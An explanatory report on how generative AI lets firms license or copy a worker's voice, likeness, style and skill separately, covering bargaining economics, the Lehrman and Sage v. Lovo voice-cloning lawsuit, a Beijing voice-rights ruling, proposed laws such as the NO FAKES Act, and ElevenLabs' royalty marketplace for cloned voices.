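# Licensing a worker's voice, likeness, style and skill separately under generative AI

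## How a worker's attributes can be separated, owned and priced

Performers, photographers, illustrators and many office workers earn their living from attributes that a client could once get only by hiring them, such as a voice, a face, a way of drawing or a practised way of calming an angry caller. Given recordings or past work, generative AI models, which produce speech, images, video or text, can imitate one of these attributes separately from the others. A firm can then license, buy or take that attribute without hiring the person.

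An *attribute* is something a worker brings to a job that a generative model can imitate. The four that matter for pay are voice, likeness, style and skill. *Unbundling* means selling or using one of them without hiring the person who has it. It has reached voice actors, film actors, influencers, fashion models, photographers, illustrators and call-centre staff on very different terms. Some have union contracts that require their consent, while others are cloned without any agreement. Technology and law explain part of the difference, and much of the rest depends on what each side can do if they don't reach a deal.

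### What a narrator sells

A publisher pays a narrator one fee to record a nine-hour novel. The publisher is buying her voice, which a regular listener would recognise within a sentence, and her style of delivery, including her pace, her pauses and the slight Glasgow accent she gives the doctor but not his wife. It is also buying her skill in judgement, such as when she works out that the brother is lying in chapter two and reads the line so that it still makes sense in chapter nine, or calls the editor about a misprint. The fee also covers several days of her time in a booth. It does not cover her likeness, because an audiobook has no picture, but a television advertiser would have paid for that too.

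Time differs from a worker's other attributes because no model copies it. A publisher that wanted only an audiobook narrator's voice used to have to pay for her days in the booth for each book, which kept her attributes bundled together. She could refuse any book by not turning up, so nobody needed a consent clause. A publisher that can clone her voice from an old recording no longer needs her time, so she now needs a law, a contract or a technical barrier to enforce a refusal.

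### Ways of copying each attribute

A *voice clone* is a speech model that reads any text in a particular person's voice. Current systems seldom need to learn that voice from scratch. A general model first learns how speech works from a huge number of speakers. A smaller network then converts a sample of the target's speech into a list of numbers, called a speaker embedding, which steers the general model towards that voice. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes such a model, trained on more than five million hours of speech, that needs a three-second sample to clone a new speaker. The model can also use the sample and its transcript as the start of a recording and continue in the same manner, which preserves more of the rhythm and intonation.

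The Qwen Team and the San Francisco company Zyphra both released their models under open licences. Zyphra's model clones voices in real time on a laptop or smartphone, according to *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026). An online cloning service can ask for proof of consent before it accepts a recording, but nobody can ask this of a person who runs the model at home. Voice cloning is also spreading to video. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes how one extra layer and a fairly short round of further training let a model that generates video with sound produce speech in a voice from a short reference recording. On 674 pairings of speaker and text, automatic speaker-recognition systems scored its output as closer to the real voices than the output of five dedicated cloning systems.

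A cloned voice can sound as real as a human one in a short clip. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used a commercial tool from ElevenLabs to clone 40 speakers from about four minutes of recordings each, then played clones and real recordings to 50 listeners. Listeners judged the clones to be human 58 percent of the time and the real recordings 62 percent of the time, according to Speech Technology's *AI Voices Indistinguishable from Human Ones, Study Finds*. Cloning the voices took "minimal expertise, only a few minutes of voice recordings, and almost no money", Lavan said in Queen Mary University of London's *AI-generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices*. However, each voice read only one sentence, an easier test than nine hours of a novel, and the researchers removed breaths and stray noises from both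 the clones and the real recordings.

Voice cloning reproduces a speaker's delivery less faithfully than the sound of her voice. Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, recorded 86 non-native speakers of English reading a standard passage and cloned them with three widely used systems. They asked 177 listeners to rate originals and clones in shuffled order. Average warmth rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a five-point scale. The clones also sounded more authoritative, more like customer service and more like native English speakers, and their pace varied less. Longer samples, 37 seconds on average, did not remove the effect. The speakers were ordinary people recruited online, so a clone might preserve more of a trained narrator's manner, or it might lose more. Imperfect copying protects her only partly, because listeners also said they trusted the clones more than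 the originals, and a client may not miss what the clone leaves out.

A *digital replica* is a computer-made copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness that a producer uses to create performances. To copy a performer's likeness, a studio can use a ring of cameras to photograph the face and body from all sides under changing light. Software turns the photographs into a three-dimensional figure, and an animator or another actor's recorded movements control it. A studio can also train a video model on many frames of existing footage of one face until the model can place that face in new scenes. A *synthetic performer* is an AI-made performer who is not recognisable as any real person, so there is no particular person to ask for permission.

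Capturing an illustrator's style takes less equipment. Someone takes an image model already trained on a very large stock of captioned pictures and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a few of the illustrator's pictures, each labeled with the same invented word. This adjusts the model slightly until prompts containing that word produce images with the line, palette and composition those pictures share. The user can then ask for any subject in that style.

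Reproducing a worker's skill takes more material than reproducing their voice, likeness or style. A model trains on records of work, such as chat transcripts with their outcomes, drafts with an editor's corrections, and worked answers by specialists. It learns to predict what a skilled person would do next, and developers can then use ratings from experts or customers to reinforce its better attempts. The training data usually combines many workers' records, so the resulting skill can seldom be traced to a particular person.

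### What the law protects

Copyright covers works and recordings, but not a person's voice or style. Copying an audiobook requires permission from its owner, usually the publisher, but US copyright law expressly permits a new recording that merely imitates the sounds of an old one. An illustrator likewise owns each picture but not the style of drawing. Whether a firm may copy protected works to train a model is a separate, contested question.

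Identity falls under a different body of law, the *right of publicity*, which is a legal right to control the commercial use of one's name, image or voice. The right varies by country. Most US states grant some version of it but differ in how they treat name, image and likeness, according to Lutes (2025), *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy*, a volume that economists wrote for the US Copyright Office. In *Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo*, a federal court in New York has had to decide how such rights apply to two voice actors whose voices a company cloned without their agreement. Style falls between identity and copyright without fitting neatly into either. It has no precise legal definition, and a creator could accidentally come too close to someone else's style, according to the volume.

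No comparable right covers skill. Employment contracts mostly govern it, and under them the employer normally owns the records of the work. The worker keeps the skill and can take it to another firm, but usually has no say over a model trained on those records.

A contract can give a worker more protection where the law gives little. In one example from Lutes's volume, an advertising agency wants to change a word after the recording session and can use a voice clone instead of calling the actor back. The economists expect the two sides to agree easily on an original fee that includes the value of later imitations. This assumes that nobody can easily replicate the voice without the studio recordings. Cloning from three seconds of speech has undercut that assumption, since an actor's demo reel contains enough. The volume acknowledges that recordings made before the technology existed are a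 harder case. For example, two podcasters used an AI imitation of the comedian George Carlin, who died in 2008, and his estate sued and later settled. No one could have priced such a use into his old contracts.

The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that if bargaining costs little, a right ends up with whoever values it most, regardless of who held it first. Economists therefore have a reason to care less than performers do about who starts with the right. A singer who owns her voice can license it, while one who does not can pay imitators to stop. The voice may be used the same way in both cases, but the singer receives money in the first and pays it in the second. Bargaining does have costs, as the volume points out, and one singer is easier to find than an unknown number of imitators, which favours giving the right to the singer. But a famous singer with an exclusive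 right can charge close to a monopoly price, and fewer people will then make new work with the voice.

### Pay for a bundle

*The Importance of Bundling in a Gorman-Lancaster Model of Earnings* (Heckman and Scheinkman, 1987) examines what happens to pay when workers cannot sell one ability without the others. It models a worker's earnings as the sum of the amount of each characteristic the worker has, multiplied by that characteristic's price in the worker's sector. If workers could sell each characteristic separately, they would sell it in the sector that paid most, and price differences between sectors would not last. Because workers must take all their characteristics with them when they change sectors, the same characteristic can earn more in one sector than in another. The paper's US evidence rejected the hypothesis that characteristics have a uniform price across sectors.

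Suppose advertising pays 30 for a unit of voice and 10 for a unit of judgement, while audiobooks pay 10 for voice and 30 for judgement. A narrator with three units of voice and one of judgement earns 100 in advertising and would earn 60 in audiobooks. Audiobook publishers would pay more for her judgement, but she cannot sell it to them while selling her voice to advertisers. The extra 40 she earns in advertising is a rent, meaning pay beyond what it would take to keep her there. A narrator with two units of each would earn 80 in either sector, and so receives no rent.

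In Edmond and Mongey's theory (*Unbundling Labor*, 2021), that rent survives as long as occupations differ enough in the skills they use. As occupations grow more alike, each skill comes to have the same price in all of them, the market pays workers "as if the workers were divisible", and competition eliminates the rent. If both sectors in the example came to pay 22 for either attribute, each narrator would earn 88, so the specialist would lose 12 and the all-rounder would gain 8. Edmond and Mongey think something like this has happened in low-skill jobs in the United States, which became more similar in their requirements between the 2000s and the 2010s while pay within them became more equal. High-skill jobs became less similar, and pay within them became less equal.

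Workers in their model still sell all their skills together. Choné, Gozlan and Kramarz, in *Workers-to-Firms Matching When Skills Become Unbundled*, let firms and workers trade single tasks as the cost of doing so falls. As in the example, generalists tend to gain and specialists tend to lose. *When workers' skills become unbundled* (2022) uses Swedish data to show that a skill pays more where employers rely on people who specialise in it, and that the wages of generalists have risen relative to those of specialists. This fits the theory, although other changes in the labour market could have had the same effect.

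These models don't fully fit generative AI, because in all of them an hour of skill goes to one employer at a time. Unbundling changes the price of skill, which stays scarce, but a voice clone can read for a thousand clients in the same hour. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) describes how competition pushes the price of such a good down to the cost of making one more copy, which is close to zero for information. Sellers can then earn a return only by limiting copying, through intellectual property, secrecy or market power. The need to be present used to limit how much a narrator could supply, so a narrator whose voice can be cloned has to find another limit.

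### The price of one attribute

What she can charge for a clone depends on her *fallback* and the client's, that is, on what each gets if they make no deal. A simple formula captures it:

price = L + b(C − L)

L is the income the seller loses by licensing, such as fees from sessions the client will no longer book. C is the most the buyer would pay, which cannot exceed the cost of the buyer's next best option. Any price between L and C leaves both better off than no deal, so the gain they divide is C − L. The seller's share of that gain is b, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects patience, information and how urgently she needs the money. If L is larger than C, no price suits both and she should not license.

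Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the publisher wants her voice in particular because she has read eleven books of a series. It would pay up to 60,000 to avoid changing narrators, and licensing would cost her 20,000 in lost sessions. If the two sides split the gain evenly, the price is 20,000 + 0.5 × (60,000 − 20,000), or 40,000.

Now suppose that the publisher is starting a new series and can get an equally good voice for 5,000. It will not pay her more than that, so C is 5,000. L becomes 0, because if she refuses, the publisher will use the other voice and she will lose the sessions anyway. The price is therefore 0 + 0.5 × 5,000, or 2,500, even though her voice is as good as before.

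*Bargaining power*, the ability to move a price or a term in one's own favour, including by refusing, comes mostly from the fallbacks and much less from haggling. If b fell to 0.25 while her voice remained irreplaceable, she would still get 30,000.

Sellers can try to change the buyer's fallback by acting together, as Vincent and colleagues recommend for journalists, researchers and creative workers. Suppose ten narrators would suit the new series equally well and no other voice would do. If they bargain separately, they undercut each other, and one of them gets 2,500. If all ten bargain as a group, the publisher again faces the loss of 60,000 and the group again has 20,000 of work to protect, so the price returns to 40,000, or 4,000 each. Competition law hinders many such groups because self-employed people who fix prices together can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want governments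 to create safe harbours for them.

A group has bargaining power only over its members' voices. The Qwen Team's models can also use a written description to make a new voice that isn't modeled on any particular person. If such a voice would satisfy the publisher and costs 500 to produce, C is 500, and the price is 250 whether the publisher bargains with one narrator or ten.

We can value a legal right the same way. If nothing stops the publisher from cloning her old recordings without permission, its next best option costs almost nothing, so C falls to whatever it would pay to avoid a dispute. A right to refuse that courts will enforce raises C again, but only to the cost of the cheapest lawful substitute.

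### Other people's data

The cheap AI substitute for a worker is made largely from recordings of other people. Economists call the underlying problem a data externality, in which one person's data reveals something about similar people who had no part in the transaction. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this lowers the price of everyone's data.

Their opening example has a platform that wants to predict two users. Each user's data is a random number, and the two numbers have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if either fully determines the other. Information about either user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values privacy at one half, so the platform can buy that user's data. The second user values privacy at v. If both numbers have a variance of 1, the first sale already reveals a share ρ² of what there is to learn about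 the second user. Selling her own data reveals only the remainder, so she will accept any payment above v(1 − ρ²). That threshold is v if the data are unrelated and 0.19v at a correlation of 0.9, and it approaches zero as ρ approaches 1.

The second user may sell her data for almost nothing even if she values her privacy very highly, because refusing to sell would no longer protect it. Her sale in turn exposes the first user, whose price also collapses, so the platform gets both users' data for about zero. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve this problem and can make it worse.

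The model concerns the privacy of people who use online platforms, so it applies to performers only by analogy, through both terms of the bargaining formula. When thousands of narrators have already contributed recordings, one more adds little to a speech model, which lowers C. One narrator's refusal also does little to keep the model from competing with her, which lowers L. Very distinctive performers should suffer less, because other people's recordings reveal less about them. The externality can also be beneficial. In *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), a second formal model, other people's data can help a consumer if it reveals nothing about her own preferences and only helps filter out noise that affects everyone's information alike.

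Acemoglu and colleagues propose a mediator that would remove from each user's data whatever it reveals about others. This looks hard to apply to voices, because much of what a general speech model learns from any one narrator is features she shares with other narrators.

Paying workers for training data can also affect their ordinary sales. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) model a platform that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside the output of an AI trained on both creators' work. Customers differ in taste, and the AI can match any taste exactly. The platform sets one price for the creators' work and another for the AI's. Each creator bears a cost to stay on the platform, and a creator who leaves takes her training data with her.

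If the platform pays nothing for training, the weaker creator stays only as long as her work sells. The platform needs her data, so it keeps the price of creators' work low enough that customers keep buying from her. If a rule makes the platform share its AI revenue, her share covers the cost of staying, so the platform raises the price of creators' work. Her sales drop to zero, but she still supplies data. The AI is neither better nor cheaper than it was without the rule. Both creators end up with more money, and customers are worse off.

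The argument depends on the creator being able to hurt the platform by leaving, for example when a training licence expires or she stops supplying new work. If the platform can keep using a model after she leaves, her exit is no threat, and her sales are unprotected even without the rule. The result is also purely theoretical, so evidence on actual sales has to come from elsewhere, such as a stock-image marketplace that began to admit AI images. The result does identify a cost that a seller could easily leave out of L, which is that a client who pays for the data may have less reason to keep buying the work.

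### Three questions for each case

Whether a single attribute is traded or taken, it matters who could refuse. A right of publicity, a union contract, a platform's consent check or being irreplaceable can each allow a person to refuse. But refusing gives the person leverage only if the other side loses something by it. An illustrator can decline a licence and find that the buyer needed only the style, which no licence covers.

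The parties can set the payment in several ways. A *buyout* is a single payment that covers all later use, so the seller has to guess what that use will be worth. If the publisher in the example uses the clone it bought for 40,000 on forty books, she has earned 1,000 a book. A *royalty* rises with use or sales, so she doesn't have to guess, provided she can check the count. Screen actors have long had *residuals*, payments under a union contract when a production is shown again or in another market. Payment for a *training licence*, which is permission to use recordings, images or other work to train a model, often comes from a pool, and the rule for dividing the pool then matters as much as its size.

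In the example with the irreplaceable voice, the publisher pays 40,000 for something worth 60,000 to it, a gain of 20,000. If a suitable voice for the new series is also worth 60,000, the publisher pays 2,500 and gains 57,500. Some of that gain may reach listeners as cheaper audiobooks. Some may go to an *incumbent*, a firm that held the catalogue, the platform or the audience before generative AI arrived and can now charge both the people who supply voices and the people who want them.

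## Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo: two voices cloned without agreement

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. He has worked on television series such as *Blue Bloods*, and she has voiced advertisements and a Marvel video game. In May 2024 they sued Lovo, a company in Berkeley, California, that turns its subscribers' text into spoken narration. They accused it of cloning their voices and selling the clones.

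Most of what follows comes from Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025), his ruling of 10 July 2025 on Lovo's motion to dismiss. At that stage a US court assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. The facts below are therefore the actors' account, and no court has tested them.

### The recordings and the clones

Both actors dealt with Lovo through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, without knowing who the buyer was. In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg", whom they identify as Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee, asked Sage for recordings. When she asked what they were for, he replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only, which "will not require rights of any sort". She asked whether anyone would broadcast them, and he repeated his answer. She delivered the recordings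 for $400.

In May 2020 "User25199087", whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman to make recordings for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the buyer would not use the scripts for anything else or rearrange them. The user gave it, and Lehrman delivered the recordings for $1,200.

Lovo cloned each actor's voice from recordings and offered the clones to subscribers as "Sally Coleman" and "Kyle Snow". The actors found out in July 2023, when they heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had cooperated on the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. According to the complaint, Kyle Snow was the default voice in Lovo's software and customers may have used it in hundreds of thousands of projects. Lovo had also played one of Sage's recordings next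 to her clone in a 2020 investor pitch, which it then posted on YouTube.

The actors normally charge hundreds to thousands of dollars a project for the use of their voices and their time in the studio, but Lovo's subscribers paid them nothing.

When the actors' lawyers demanded in August 2023 that Lovo stop, the company replied that it had made the two "fictitious characters" from the Fiverr recordings. It called this use "fully permissioned", said the characters "are not popular and sales are negligible", and said it had removed them. The actors allege that both voices stayed available. Law360's *Lehrman et al v. Lovo, Inc* reported that in July 2024 Lovo argued the actors had not plausibly shown that the voices they had heard were theirs and not synthetic ones. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier letter. Proof of negligible sales might reduce what Lovo owed, but it would not show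 that the actors had given permission.

### Contract and identity

The contract claims survived. New York requires a signed written record of any contract that the parties cannot complete within a year, and a promise never to use a recording for other purposes has no end date. Lovo argued that chat messages between usernames did not meet this requirement. Oetken disagreed because the messages described the recordings, the price and the limits on use, and New York accepts any symbol as a signature if the sender means to be bound by it.

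Under Fiverr's standard terms, the buyer of a voice-over can use it forever and for any purpose except commercials and broadcast advertising, which require a higher paid tier. Lovo had not paid for one, but it argued that the basic licence covered training its model. The judge found it plausible that the chats had narrowed the licence to research in Lehrman's case and to test scripts in Sage's. An actor who had delivered the same recordings without asking any questions would have had a much weaker reply to Lovo's argument.

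The fraud claims failed even though the actors alleged false assurances. New York limits fraud damages to what the victim lost, not what the victim might have earned, and both actors had received their agreed fees. The judge also treated the allegation that Lovo never meant to keep its promise as a matter for the contract claims.

Sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, the state's version of the right of publicity, gave the actors their best claim against the cloning itself. They prohibit using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that these sections exclude digital replicas of living people because a 2021 amendment covers replicas of the dead. The judge disagreed. New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can count as a portrait, so legislators did not need to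 add living people, and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "picture". Giving the clones invented names did not protect Lovo from the claim either.

Timing was a more serious obstacle. These claims expire one year after first publication, and Lovo had publicised the voices well before May 2023. However, republication restarts the one-year period, and the judge thought it plausible that a clone republishes the voice when it keeps producing new speech. Otherwise, a company that sold a clone for a year before the voice's owner noticed could keep selling it.

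The legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet doubts that this claim covers as much as it seems to. In *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (ROP is the right of publicity), she reads New York's cases as excluding the product itself from "trade", so that only Lovo's advertising would count. She asks how much of the actors' loss came from the advertising. If she is right, the actors could win on identity and still recover little for the thousands of narrations that replaced paid sessions. They also lost their unjust enrichment claim, which sought the gains Lovo made at their expense, because the Civil Rights Law displaces it.

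### Trademark and consumer protection

Federal trademark law lets celebrities sue when an advertiser falsely implies their endorsement. Lovo argued that this protection does not cover voices and that the actors were not famous enough. The judge accepted neither argument, but he dismissed the claim because a trademark has to tell buyers where a product comes from, and clients who hire Lehrman and Sage are buying the voice itself. He compared the voices to photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth in a calendar. An appeals court had held that those photographs showed what the calendar contained, not who made it.

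The judge also considered a newcomer who happens to sound like Lehrman. Trademark law doesn't require intent, so on the actors' theory Lehrman could sue the newcomer for speaking in his own voice.

The actors' federal false advertising claim failed too. Lovo had openly sold the voices as clones, and its promise of "full commercial rights" to subscribers concerned licensing, not the nature or quality of the product. New York's consumer protection statutes are not limited to claims about nature or quality, so the same promise supported a claim under them. Subscribers had paid for voices they were told they could use freely, but New York law prohibited some of those uses without the actors' consent. The actors could sue as competitors who had lost customers to the misleading offer.

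Oetken added that subscribers could themselves be liable under the Civil Rights Law. Tushnet would limit this liability to a subscriber's own uses in advertising or trade. An advertising agency that might have to pay for using an unauthorised clone still has a reason to pay more for an authorised one.

### Copyright in the recording, the training and the clone

Sage's claim over her recording was the only copyright claim to survive intact. Lovo had played part of the recording to investors and posted it online, and the basic Fiverr licence did not cover promotion. Tushnet expects Lovo to have a respectable defence to this claim, since courts often allow a company to use a rival's work in comparative advertising.

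The claim over the cloned speech failed on a point of law that better drafting could not fix. The owner of a sound recording can stop others from duplicating, remixing or altering the sounds in it, but the statute allows others to record new sounds that imitate them, however closely.

If Sage had recorded the sentence "Doors open at nine" and a subscriber made Sally Coleman read "Your order has shipped", the second file would contain none of the sounds in the first. It would have the same timbre, pace and breathiness, but a human impressionist could copy those without infringing copyright, and the judge saw no reason to treat software differently. In effect, the actors wanted copyright in their voices, which nobody has. The judge left open whether a clone that regenerated an entire recording, with the same words and sound, would infringe.

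Training raises a separate question, because a company ordinarily copies recordings to train on them. The complaint alleged only that Lovo had used the voices "to train" its software, without explaining what training involves, so the judge could not tell which of the actors' rights Lovo might have infringed. He dismissed the claim but allowed the actors to amend it, and remarked that fixing it might be "even straightforward". Lovo argued in one sentence that its copying was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and the judge left that question open as well.

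### Lovo's bankruptcy

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss the training claim. The judge scheduled a hearing for 16 June 2026, but it never took place because Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on 27 May (Lovo, *Notice of Bankruptcy*, 2026). In a Chapter 7 case, a trustee sells the company's assets and distributes the proceeds to its creditors, and lawsuits against the company stop automatically. The judge put the case on hold the next day, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026).

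Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that the court lists the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, in which creditors can expect little or nothing, and that the suit will probably go no further.

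The actors had sued on behalf of everyone whose voice Lovo used without permission, and Lovo advertised that it had built its software from "1000s of voices". Even if the trustee paid out all the stated assets and the group had only 1,000 members, each would receive $245, less than Sage's original fee. The $1,600 that Lovo paid on Fiverr may therefore be all the two actors ever get from it. Much of the benefit went to subscribers, who got narration without paying for a studio session.

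Other voice professionals are suing companies that can afford to pay. In October 2026 a California judge refused to throw out a suit by David Greene, a former host on the US public radio network NPR, over a voice in Google's NotebookLM software (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). Like the Lovo ruling, this decision only lets the case proceed. Book narrators and others have also sued Google and Meta over the use of their voices to develop AI, and both companies have asked judges to dismiss the suits (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, August 2026).

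### A voice actor's award in Beijing

Yin, a Chinese voice actor in a similar position, won damages. Yin had made a recording for a media company, which gave it to a software developer. The developer built a product that read any text in Yin's voice, and a third company bought the product and resold it inside its own software. Yin noticed the voice in short online videos and asked for 600,000 yuan, according to a case summary from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO).

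The Beijing Internet Court ruled on 23 April 2024 that a person's rights in her voice extend to an AI voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can recognise her by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. It ordered a media company and a developer to pay 250,000 yuan (about $34,500 by China Daily's conversion). It set the sum after considering the price of similar products and how often people had played the voice. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, according to ciplawyer.cn's *China's first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024).

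China's Civil Code separates a person's identity from copyright more clearly than the New York court had to. Someone who owns the copyright in a portrait still needs the sitter's consent to publish it, and the code applies its portrait rules to voices. The media company could therefore own the copyright in a recording and still have no right to let anyone clone the speaker's voice. The reseller had to apologise but paid no damages, because it had bought the product at a reasonable price and had reason to believe the developer had permission.

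Other Chinese voice actors may not get the same result. According to the law firm Marks & Clerk, a court in Chengdu found in December 2024 that an AI voice did not infringe the rights of another professional, who worked in advertising and audiobooks but was not a celebrity.

### Statutes and bills

Lehrman and Sage benefited from living in a state whose statute already mentioned voices. Tennessee went further with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, in force since July 2024. The act adds voice to the state's existing protection of name and likeness. It also covers companies that supply a tool whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised copies of people's voices or likenesses, so a performer doesn't have to pursue every user.

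The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right for everyone in the United States. The bill would make individuals and companies liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised digital replica (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). Platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on 18 June 2026 and ordered an amended version sent to the full Senate, the latest step listed in LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). It is still a bill, and the House has its own version.

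Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to amend copyright law so that people could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice, with protection lasting 50 years after death. It planned for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026. Britain has no general right of publicity, so performers must rely on narrower rules, such as data protection and the law against falsely implying an endorsement. The performers' union Equity is campaigning for a statutory personality right.

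### Free speech and signing the right away

Critics of such rights worry most about parody, satire and reporting. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, oppose the NO FAKES bill because they expect platforms to remove lawful material whenever someone complains. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* quotes Amy Bos of NetChoice describing a "dangerous financial incentive" to do so, and gives the maximum penalty as $750,000. Three Republican senators, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, also raised free-speech concerns, although the committee's vote was unanimous, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

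The bill's supporters reply that it preserves free speech. The office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, its House sponsor, makes this point in *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). New York's existing statute shows how an exception can work, since it does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest. The Danish proposal exempts parody and satire.

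Exceptions of this kind help a speaker who gets to court, but they do less to address the critics' main worry, that a platform can avoid any risk by deleting a clip when it receives a complaint. That objection has much less force against a law limited to companies that sell voice clones of working actors for commercial narration. Such a law would have covered Lehrman and Sage without requiring platforms to judge satire.

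The second objection is that people could lose a right if they are able to sell it. Oetken gave two examples from trademark law. The explorer Jacques Cousteau assigned his intellectual property to a society, which later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business. A court also ordered an influencer to hand her social media accounts to a company that had bought the trademark rights in her name, although an appeals court later set aside part of that decision. A young actor could sign over her voice in a first contract, for one job's pay, and find years later that she needs a client's permission to clone it herself.

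The NO FAKES bill would cap licences for digital replicas at ten years, according to Ground News. Legislators can also regulate the contract, as New York has done by requiring fashion models' separate consent to a digital replica. Banning licences altogether would protect actors from bad deals but take away the royalties some now earn from clones they agreed to.

A ten-year cap on a licence rules out a permanent buyout but does not regulate the price. An actor whom the client can easily replace may have to accept a low fee for those ten years and again at renewal. She would still be better off than Lehrman and Sage, who never had the chance to set a price for a clone.

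## ElevenLabs' voice marketplace: royalties for cloned voices

ElevenLabs, which Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski founded in London in 2022, sells synthetic speech for audiobooks, games and telephone agents. In its Voice Library, people offer clones of their own voices and earn a royalty when other customers use them. Unlike Lehrman and Sage, they agreed to the cloning. Their royalties therefore give an idea of how much people can earn by consenting to cloning when thousands of others offer their voices too.

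### From recording to royalty

A creator, as ElevenLabs calls anyone who offers a voice, needs a subscription of at least $22 a month to make the clone. She uploads about two hours of clean recordings and then reads a short text aloud within a set time, a check that ElevenLabs' *Payouts* calls a Voice Captcha. The live reading makes it harder to clone someone from old recordings, which were all that Lovo had. Training the clone then takes a few hours. She can collect royalties afterwards without a paid subscription. Residents of Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data, cannot take part.

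Next she chooses a notice period, from zero to two years, during which existing customers can keep using her voice after she withdraws it. She can turn on "live moderation", which checks customers' text for prohibited content. ElevenLabs says creators also choose the permitted uses and a price tier. Its staff then review the voice for problems such as hate speech, risks to children and references to celebrities.

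Once the voice is in the library, customers can find it by language, accent or age, or by uploading a recording and asking for similar voices. They can use it immediately, with a commercial licence included. ElevenLabs pays the creator based on how many characters of text paying customers turn into speech with the voice. Payments go out about once a week, provided she has reached the minimum, which is $10 in most countries. Free users can use the voice too, but she earns nothing from them. If she lives outside the United States, ElevenLabs may withhold up to 30 percent of her earnings from American customers for tax.

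### Two years' notice

A creator can withdraw her voice at any time, but the withdrawal takes full effect only when the notice period ends. If she chose two years and withdraws in December 2026, customers who already use her voice can make new recordings with it until December 2028 and keep all the recordings they have made. Under ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), she can lengthen the notice period but not shorten it. If she turns on moderation, it applies only to customers who add the voice afterward.

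ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2024), its earlier terms for creators outside Europe, let a creator end every customer's licence early by paying a fee, which ElevenLabs set by estimating the revenue it would lose. The current terms no longer include this option. They do preserve data protection rights, and European law generally lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data, so creators in Europe may have a faster way out.

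Creators who want to be able to withdraw their voices quickly earn less, because ElevenLabs pays more for longer notice and some customers insist on it. Simon Patrick produces audiobooks with the software and licenses his own voice. In June 2025 he said on The Creative Penn, a podcast for authors, that he ignores any voice with less than a year's notice and generally picks only those with two years'. He also advised anyone who wants to earn money to turn moderation off, because leaving it on rules a voice out for most audiobooks. A creator who turns moderation off and sets two years' notice lets strangers use her voice to read almost anything, and she cannot stop those who already have it for two years.

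Patrick's caution makes sense for a producer. A voice owner who could withdraw immediately in the middle of a series would be as hard to replace as the series narrator in the bargaining example, and could raise her price. The notice period prevents her from gaining that leverage.

### The default rate

In 2024 a creator could set her own price, up to 20 cents per 1,000 characters. If she did, free users could not try the voice, and a high price could make it more expensive for paying customers. The terms of March 2026 offer only a default rate, which ElevenLabs calculates from "factors that we determine", including the customer's subscription and the creator's notice period. About two months later the company still described creators as choosing a price tier, but under these terms they can raise their rate only by choosing a longer notice period. ElevenLabs can also suspend payments at its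 discretion.

Royalties for telephone agents have a separate cap of one cent per minute of conversation. A voice used on calls for eight hours without a break would earn its owner at most $4.80.

### Royalties on one novel

In 2023, Patrick used an early version of the software to turn his daughter Abby's 70,000-word first novel into an audiobook. A book of that length has about 420,000 characters. ElevenLabs' *How much do voice actors make?*, from about 2024, gives a default rate of roughly 1.1 to 3 cents per 1,000 characters, so the voice's creator would earn about $4.62 to $12.60. At the old maximum of 20 cents, the creator would have earned $84.

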